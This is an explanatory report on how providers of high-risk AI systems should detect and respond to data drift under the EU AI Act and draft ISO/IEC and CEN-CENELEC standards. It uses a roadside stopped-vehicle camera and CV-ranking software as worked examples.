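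Drift tests can help a provider choose which records to label. Rabanser and colleagues labelled the images that their classifier most confidently identified as new, and measured the model's accuracy on those. They could distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because this sample consists of the most unusual inputs, the provider needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall miss rate.

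### What the ISO/IEC draft and AESIA ask for

For a model that no longer learns in service, clause 5.1.5 of ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 requires the organisation to regularly collect a data set representative of the system's use and verify robustness on it with the same thresholds as before release. The risk assessment determines how often these checks take place, with high-risk applications needing them more frequently. The draft does not specify a drift test, an alarm level or a minimum frequency.

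Applying "the same thresholds" can leave an excessive overall miss rate undetected. After the drift, the camera's detection rate is still 5 percentage points lower in rain than in clear weather and 17 points lower in fog. These drops are within the limits of 7 and 19, so the camera passes both checks even though its overall miss rate is 8.0%, above the 5% limit. The clause also sets the goal of verifying that the domain in use is still compatible with the one on which the organisation validated the system. A provider pursuing that goal will add the overall limit to its thresholds and recalculate the overall miss rate with the current weather mix.

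Clause 5.1.6 covers systems that continue to learn. The organisation must assess the updated network on both the new and the previous data distribution, and record the results. Suppose the camera learns from its foggy footage, and its miss rate falls from 20% to 12% in fog but rises from 3% to 5% in clear weather. The overall miss rate then falls from 8.0% to 7.2% with the new mix, but rises from 4.6% to 5.8% with the old one. A provider that tested only on recent data would install the update and find out in spring that the camera had become worse in clear weather.

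If the life cycle includes a re-evaluation, for example at midlife, the organisation must repeat the original verification and validation and document how the network and the domain have changed. This helps detect slow drift because it requires a comparison with the starting point.

AESIA advises providers to build dashboards for the robustness metrics into the system and to give deployers a way to report degradation beyond the documented limits. It says that deployers need enough training to recognise such degradation, and that feedback should distinguish misuse by the deployer from faults in the system and from wrong assumptions about the deployer's needs. AESIA also extends its advice on continuous learning to systems that the provider retrains periodically, so the advice will cover many more products.

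Its classification of degradation is less helpful. Two of the three types it lists are changes over time, one in the inputs and one in the relation between inputs and answers. The other is a model too simple for its task, which is a defect present from the start and needs a different remedy.

AESIA sensibly assumes that drift will occur in its example of a system that classifies reports to the police as true or false. Officers can enter the correct answer when the system makes an error, and the provider uses anonymised copies for later training. But these corrections cover only the errors that somebody discovered. If the system wrongly labels a report as false and nobody investigates it, the error never enters the data. The provider would need officers to investigate a random sample of reports, including those labelled false, to estimate how often this happens.

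### Logs and access to field data

Monitoring for drift depends on records. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging, lists changes that a system's logs can include, such as changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy and data quality. Logging must support the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation. The draft also defines an expected change that does not happen as an event. For the camera, this could be a lane that stays open after a patrol has reported a stopped vehicle, which is information the camera cannot produce alone.

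If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, CEN also requires logs to be kept until somebody can identify the harm. A collision with a stopped vehicle is irreversible, and investigators may take months to connect it with a missed detection. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrotechnical association VDE, a companion ISO/IEC draft on logging covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions. The log could therefore include an operator's decision to reopen a lane.

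The provider may still be unable to see any of this data. The road authority holds the footage, incident log and control-room records, while an employer holds the CVs and knows whom it hired. According to VDE, the companion draft allows third parties access only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion. Privacy law and commercial caution will often make a deployer reluctant to share raw data, even with a provider that needs it to meet its monitoring duty under Article 72 of the AI Act.

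Much of the monitoring does not require raw data. Once a month, the road authority could send the provider the number of stops and misses in each kind of weather, the number of false alarms and the number of overrides. From these eight figures, the provider can calculate the mix, the PSI and the miss rates. Tests on images can run on the authority's computers, which then send only the results. The provider should include this exchange in the contract and the instructions for use before the sale, because Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions.

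Counts work less well for CV ranking. A small employer may receive ten applications a month, so a table by age and sex could identify individuals, and the employer would need years to reach the sample sizes in the X-ray study. The provider could combine counts from many employers, but a change at one employer may then not be visible in the total. True outcomes are also missing for every applicant the employer rejected. To learn anything about these applicants, the employer would have to ask recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs without seeing the ranking, and count how many they would have invited.

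## What a provider must show when the data have moved

The roadside camera now misses 8.0% of stopped vehicles, while its instructions for use still list a miss rate of 4.6%. Nobody has changed the model, and visibility has never fallen below the limit in the stated domain. The AI Act does not mention drift, so the provider's duties come from several articles that apply in turn as the problem becomes clearer or more serious. These duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will have practical effect from December 2027, when the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start to apply.

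### From monitoring to corrective action

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page shows. The European Union removed that power in July 2026, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The plan is still compulsory, but an assessor will have no fixed list of contents to check it against.

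The quality management standard EN 18286 covers the processes behind such a plan. The details here come from the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the published text may differ, especially since the draft failed its enquiry. The draft requires the provider's procedures to define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, including shifts in performance over time and the tolerances it accepts. For the camera, a breach could be any month in which the forecast miss rate exceeds 5%. If the provider hasn't set a figure, its staff must decide whether 6% matters when they may already have reasons to hope it doesn't.

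Article 26(5) requires the road authority, as deployer, to monitor the camera on the basis of the instructions for use and to inform the provider where relevant. If the road authority has reason to think that the camera may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. EU product law uses "risk" to mean a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose or in normal conditions of use.

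Suspending the camera completely could do more harm than the drift. The camera still detects 9,200 of every 10,000 stopped vehicles, and drivers would lose that protection in clear weather too. Article 26 does not specify whether a deployer may suspend a system only in the conditions that cause the risk. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle the question.

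Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must inform the authorities and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it.

The camera's provider should treat the 8.0% overall miss rate as a nonconformity, even though the model performs as it did before the sale. The camera still misses 3% of vehicles in clear weather, 8% in rain and 20% in fog, and only the weather has changed. But the provider judged the remaining risk acceptable when it expected 5% of stops to be in fog, and that judgement no longer holds on this road, where the share is 25%. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the life cycle.

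CEN-CENELEC would then have the provider determine how severe the nonconformity is, find its cause, check whether similar ones exist elsewhere and review whether the correction worked. If the provider has sold the same camera to three other authorities with roads in river valleys, it needs to check their weather records without waiting for complaints.

### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of a few outcomes, such as death, serious harm to health or serious damage to property, so a higher miss rate alone does not qualify. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply the definition. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance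 counts a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that an indirect causal link is enough. If the camera missed a lorry in fog, and a driver died in a collision because the lane stayed open, the provider would very likely have to report it.

Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates depend on the outcome:

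- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days
- Death: 10 days
- Other serious incidents: 15 days

These periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the control room learns of a death at once but tells the provider a week later, the provider may have only three days left. The contract should therefore require the road authority to report collisions immediately, as Article 26(5) does for serious incidents.

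The camera's provider reports to the national market surveillance authority. Under the July 2026 amendment, some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead. One example is a company whose CV-ranking software runs on a general-purpose model that the company developed itself.

After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that retrains the camera's model overnight after a collision and overwrites the old version could break this rule, even with good intentions. Providers should keep a copy of every released version, along with its settings and logs.

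### When a changed system counts as new

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the current deployer will continue to use the system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

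On this wording, drift cannot be a substantial modification, because only the weather has changed. In its draft, CEN-CENELEC tells providers to review "unintended changes to AI systems" that can result in a substantial modification, but these are also changes to the system. The original assessment therefore does not lapse when the miss rate reaches 5%, 8% or any other figure. The provider's duty to act comes from Article 20 instead.

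The law is less clear about retraining the model, which changes the system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes an employer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Schnurr treats this case as unresolved and asks the Commission to address such updates in its forthcoming guidelines. Technology companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from clear and lenient rules on updates, but the law is ambiguous on this point regardless of their interest.

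Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification depends largely on the word "affected". Retraining that brings a camera back into compliance certainly affects its compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses broader wording, referring to any change that "may affect" compliance. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, suggests a narrower test. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if, among other things, the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. A retrained camera that misses fewer vehicles in fog, and no more than before in other weather, would not meet that condition.

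If the camera's provider is unsure whether a new assessment is needed, it should carry one out. Providers do their own assessments for most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including this one, and only certain biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. The Blue Guide also says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. Retraining can change the model's response to any image, so the provider would have to retest detection in all weather, but would not have to retest the alarm connection to the control room.

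The road authority should be careful about retraining the camera on its own footage. If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the authority the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

### Narrowing the domain, retraining or revising the claim

The provider can exclude fog from the stated domain, retrain the model, or leave the domain and the model unchanged and publish a less favourable claim. The table shows the effect of each choice under the new mix, in which 60% of stops are in clear weather, 15% in rain and 25% in fog. The road authority allows at most 500 missed vehicles per 10,000.

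| Response | Camera's miss rate within its domain | Vehicles that nobody detects, per 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude fog, with no replacement | 4.0% | 2,800 |
| Exclude fog, with a replacement that misses 8% | 4.0% | 500 |
| Retrain until the camera misses 8% in fog | 5.0% | 500 |
| Revise the claim, with no other measure | 8.0% | 800 |
| Revise the claim, with patrols that find 60% of the vehicles the camera misses in fog | 8.0% | 500 |

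Excluding fog is quick, needs no new model and leaves a well-supported claim. The reported miss rate falls from 8.0% to 4.0%, which is below the original 4.6%. But if vehicles stop equally often per hour in all weather, the road is without the system a quarter of the time. To meet the authority's limit, whatever replaces the camera must miss no more than 8% of the vehicles that stop in fog.

The authority also bought the camera for use in fog, so it may have a contractual claim against the provider. Even the legal advantage of excluding fog is uncertain, because an exclusion changes the conditions of use, which are part of the intended purpose. Schnurr reads the definition of substantial modification as making no distinction between widening and narrowing that purpose, so a narrower purpose might need a new assessment too.

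Retraining is the only response that improves the camera itself, and the valley supplies the foggy footage that was scarce before. But the target is demanding. Even if retraining cuts the miss rate in fog from 20% to 12%, the overall rate is still 6.0%. There may also be a physical limit, because training cannot help the camera detect a vehicle that fog completely hides.

Retesting also takes time. If the retrained camera truly misses 6% of vehicles in fog, a test on 1,000 foggy stops has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the provider can show that the rate is below 8%. With 200 stops, the margin is 3.3 points, which is too wide to show this. The road has about 400 stops a month, 100 of them in fog, so collecting 1,000 foggy stops would take ten months unless other customers share footage. The provider also needs separate footage for training.

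Revising the claim is honest and keeps in use a camera that still detects four out of five vehicles in fog, but it could become a habit of lowering the standard to whatever the system achieves. The provider and the authority therefore need to judge the risk again. With 4,800 stops a year, the camera would miss about 384 vehicles instead of the 221 they had accepted. They should also check the origin of the 5% limit, which came from older detectors under the old mix of weather. Those detectors might also miss more than 5% in the valley, which would make the comparison fairer to the camera but the road no safer.

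For this camera, the best response is probably to revise the claim and add patrols at once, then retrain. A patrol needs to find only 60% of the vehicles that the camera misses in fog, while a replacement for the camera would have to find 92% of all vehicles that stop in fog. This comparison somewhat overstates the patrol's advantage, because a patrol may reach a vehicle 20 minutes after the camera would have closed the lane. Excluding fog is better if the camera also raises so many false alarms in fog that operators have stopped trusting it, or if its errors in fog are too unpredictable to plan for.

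### The evidence an assessor should find

An assessor who visits a year later should be able to reconstruct the whole episode from the provider's file. The duties above require most of what such a file would contain, though no provision of the Act lists its contents.

| Evidence | In the camera's file | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim and its domain | 4.6% with 80% clear weather, 15% rain and 5% fog; model version and date | A statement that somebody edited after the drift alarm |
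| The shift and its detection | Fog rose from 5% to 25% of stops in ten months; date of the first alarm | No date earlier than the first complaint |
| Effect on performance | 8.0% overall; rates and numbers of cases by weather and vehicle type | Only an average |
| Cause | New cameras in a river valley; unchanged miss rate in each kind of weather | "Model drift", with no check of other causes |
| Decision and reasons | Expected misses under each option; who decided, and when | Only the chosen option |
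| Retest | Old and new versions on the original test set and on valley footage | New data only, or new thresholds |
| Updated instructions | New rates, new mix and measures for fog; confirmation from each customer | A new file on a website, with no notice to customers |

The dates are among the most useful items. In this example, the share of stops in fog rose by 2 percentage points a month, so the miss rate passed 5% in the second month. If the provider did nothing until the tenth month, the camera missed about 70 more vehicles in those last eight months than it would have at the claimed rate. An assessor should compare the dates when the data could have revealed the problem, when the alarm was raised and when the provider first acted. A long gap before the alarm suggests weak monitoring, and a long gap after it suggests nobody had the authority or the will to act.

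When a system judges people, the provider should report the effect on groups in the same detail. If CV-ranking software loses accuracy, the file should show whether the loss falls mainly on particular groups, such as older applicants or those with foreign qualifications.

Clause 5.1.7 of the ISO/IEC draft on statistical robustness testing is the best available model for the retest. The provider must repeat the original tests and reproduce the assessments made during operation, and it should use data sets that represent the current domain. For the camera, this means testing on the original test set and footage from the valley. If the developers use some of that footage to choose between retrained versions, the provider should report the result from a separate set of stops.

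The clause applies only to re-evaluations that are already part of the system's life cycle, so a provider could schedule one for year five, ignore a drift alarm in year two, and still comply. The monitoring plan should therefore list drift alarms above a certain size as a reason for re-evaluation.

Finally, the file must identify the version that produced each result. CEN-CENELEC would require the provider to link every version to its instructions and technical documentation, and to trace it to every business the provider supplied. This matters if only half of the cameras received the retrained model, because their combined miss rate would describe neither version. If the provider withdraws the camera instead, ISO/IEC recommend a final robustness assessment, which could help the developers of its successor.

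### Changes that the provider plans in advance

Retraining raises fewer legal questions if the provider planned it before the sale. Under an exception in Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The camera does not adapt automatically, so the exception does not cover retraining by the provider's engineers.

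A second route is to plan the retraining in the initial assessment, because the definition in Article 3(23) covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan there. On this reading, a provider can plan any kind of retraining. CEN-CENELEC's draft supports this reading, since its subclause on predetermined changes covers "other situations" as well as continuous learning. But the subclause mostly describes what a provider "can" do, and the draft leaves it out of the table of clauses that would give a presumption of conformity. A provider that relies on the subclause would still have to defend its reading of the law.

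The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed scheme. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and in December 2024 it issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests nearly the same three parts for the technical documentation.

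A plan of this kind for the camera might read:

- Modification: the provider may retrain the model on new labelled footage up to twice a year, without changing its architecture, purpose or stated domain.
- Protocol: the provider tests the old and new versions on the original test set and on at least 1,000 new stops in fog. It releases the new version only if the whole confidence interval in fog is below 8% and the miss rate in other weather rises by no more than 1 percentage point.
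- Impact: the provider compares each version with the original as well as with the one before it.

The last point prevents small losses from adding up. If five updates each raised the clear-weather miss rate by 1 percentage point, every one would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the rate would rise from 3% to 8%. CEN-CENELEC likewise include the cumulative impact of all planned changes.

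| | FDA plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the plan before the sale | The FDA, as part of the application to market the device | Usually the provider itself, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses |
| Which changes it can cover | Specific automatic or manual updates within the device's intended use | Article 43(4): changes to systems that continue to learn; Article 3(23): possibly any planned change |
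| Required contents | Description, protocol and impact assessment | Description of the changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant |
| A significant change outside the plan | Normally a new application | A new conformity assessment if the change is a substantial modification |

The most important difference is that an FDA reviewer examines the plan and can reject vague limits before the manufacturer has any results to protect. The camera's provider could write that retraining "may change performance in all weather", and nobody outside the company would have to approve it. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, since this determines who later bears the burden of reassessment. The FDA's approach needs more official staff and would be hard to extend to every high-risk use in the Act. A European provider can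 still voluntarily fix numerical limits and show them to customers before the sale.

Neither scheme addresses drift itself. An approved plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the device, while monitoring still has to detect changes in the patients or the weather.

### Systems that learn from their own output

Continued learning can also make a system perform worse, independently of any change in the outside world. One cause is a feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 15(4) requires providers to limit such loops.

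Suppose the camera's provider lets it learn from its own footage and labels every clip without an alarm "no stopped vehicle". Of 10,000 stopped vehicles, 2,500 are in fog, and the camera misses 500 of these. The training data then contain 500 wrongly labelled clips of stopped vehicles in fog. If the camera learns from them and its miss rate in fog rises from 20% to 25%, the next 2,500 stops in fog will add 625 wrong labels. A test against these labels would find no missed vehicles, because the labels come from the camera's own decisions.

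CV-ranking software can produce a similar loop through the people who use it. If it gives low ranks to applicants with career breaks, recruiters who read only the top 20 CVs will rarely interview them. The employer then has almost no examples of such applicants doing the job well, and a model trained on its successful recruits will also give low ranks to later applicants with career breaks. Every label in these data may be correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

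Patrol reports and blind readings of low-ranked CVs help to break these loops because they do not depend on the system's output. The provider already needs both to monitor drift. It should also keep a fixed test set that people labelled independently, record the source of each new training label, and be able to return to an earlier version of the system.

The feedback-loop provision in Article 15(4) covers only systems that continue to learn after release. A provider that retrains a model every six months on the system's own decisions can create the same loop more slowly, and should take the same precautions.

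### What the law and the drafts leave open

The original assessment can remain legally in force after drift has made it worthless as evidence, and neither the Act nor the public drafts specify how much drift that takes. It is also unclear whether the expected frequencies of conditions such as fog are part of the intended purpose. If they are, a road authority that installs the camera in a foggy valley may be using it outside that purpose, and part of the responsibility moves to the authority. If they are only background information, the provider's claim covers the valley too. The provider can avoid the dispute by stating when the overall claim stops applying, for example when more than 7% of stops are in fog.

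Under Article 111(2), which the European Union amended in July 2026, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not say whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, and the Act's separate term "substantial modification" does not settle the question. If retraining counts, a provider that retrains an older CV-ranking system for private employers to correct for drift takes on all the Act's high-risk duties, while a competitor that leaves its drifting system alone does not.

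The Commission's guidelines could resolve some of this. Schnurr proposes criteria for when a change affects compliance, a classification of technical and organisational changes, and lists of example changes that do and do not meet the criteria, as already exist for medical device software. Numerical thresholds could help where they are feasible. For retraining, a useful example would state how large a loss of accuracy in any one group makes an update substantial, because average accuracy could hide such a loss.

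Such lists would work less well when one system's output is another's input. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The provider of the risk model recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance. The update makes the estimates more accurate, but the ward system now receives estimates outside the range on which its provider validated it, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. The hospital may be the only party that can see both systems, so it should require advance notice of every update and test the two together before the new estimates reach the ward.
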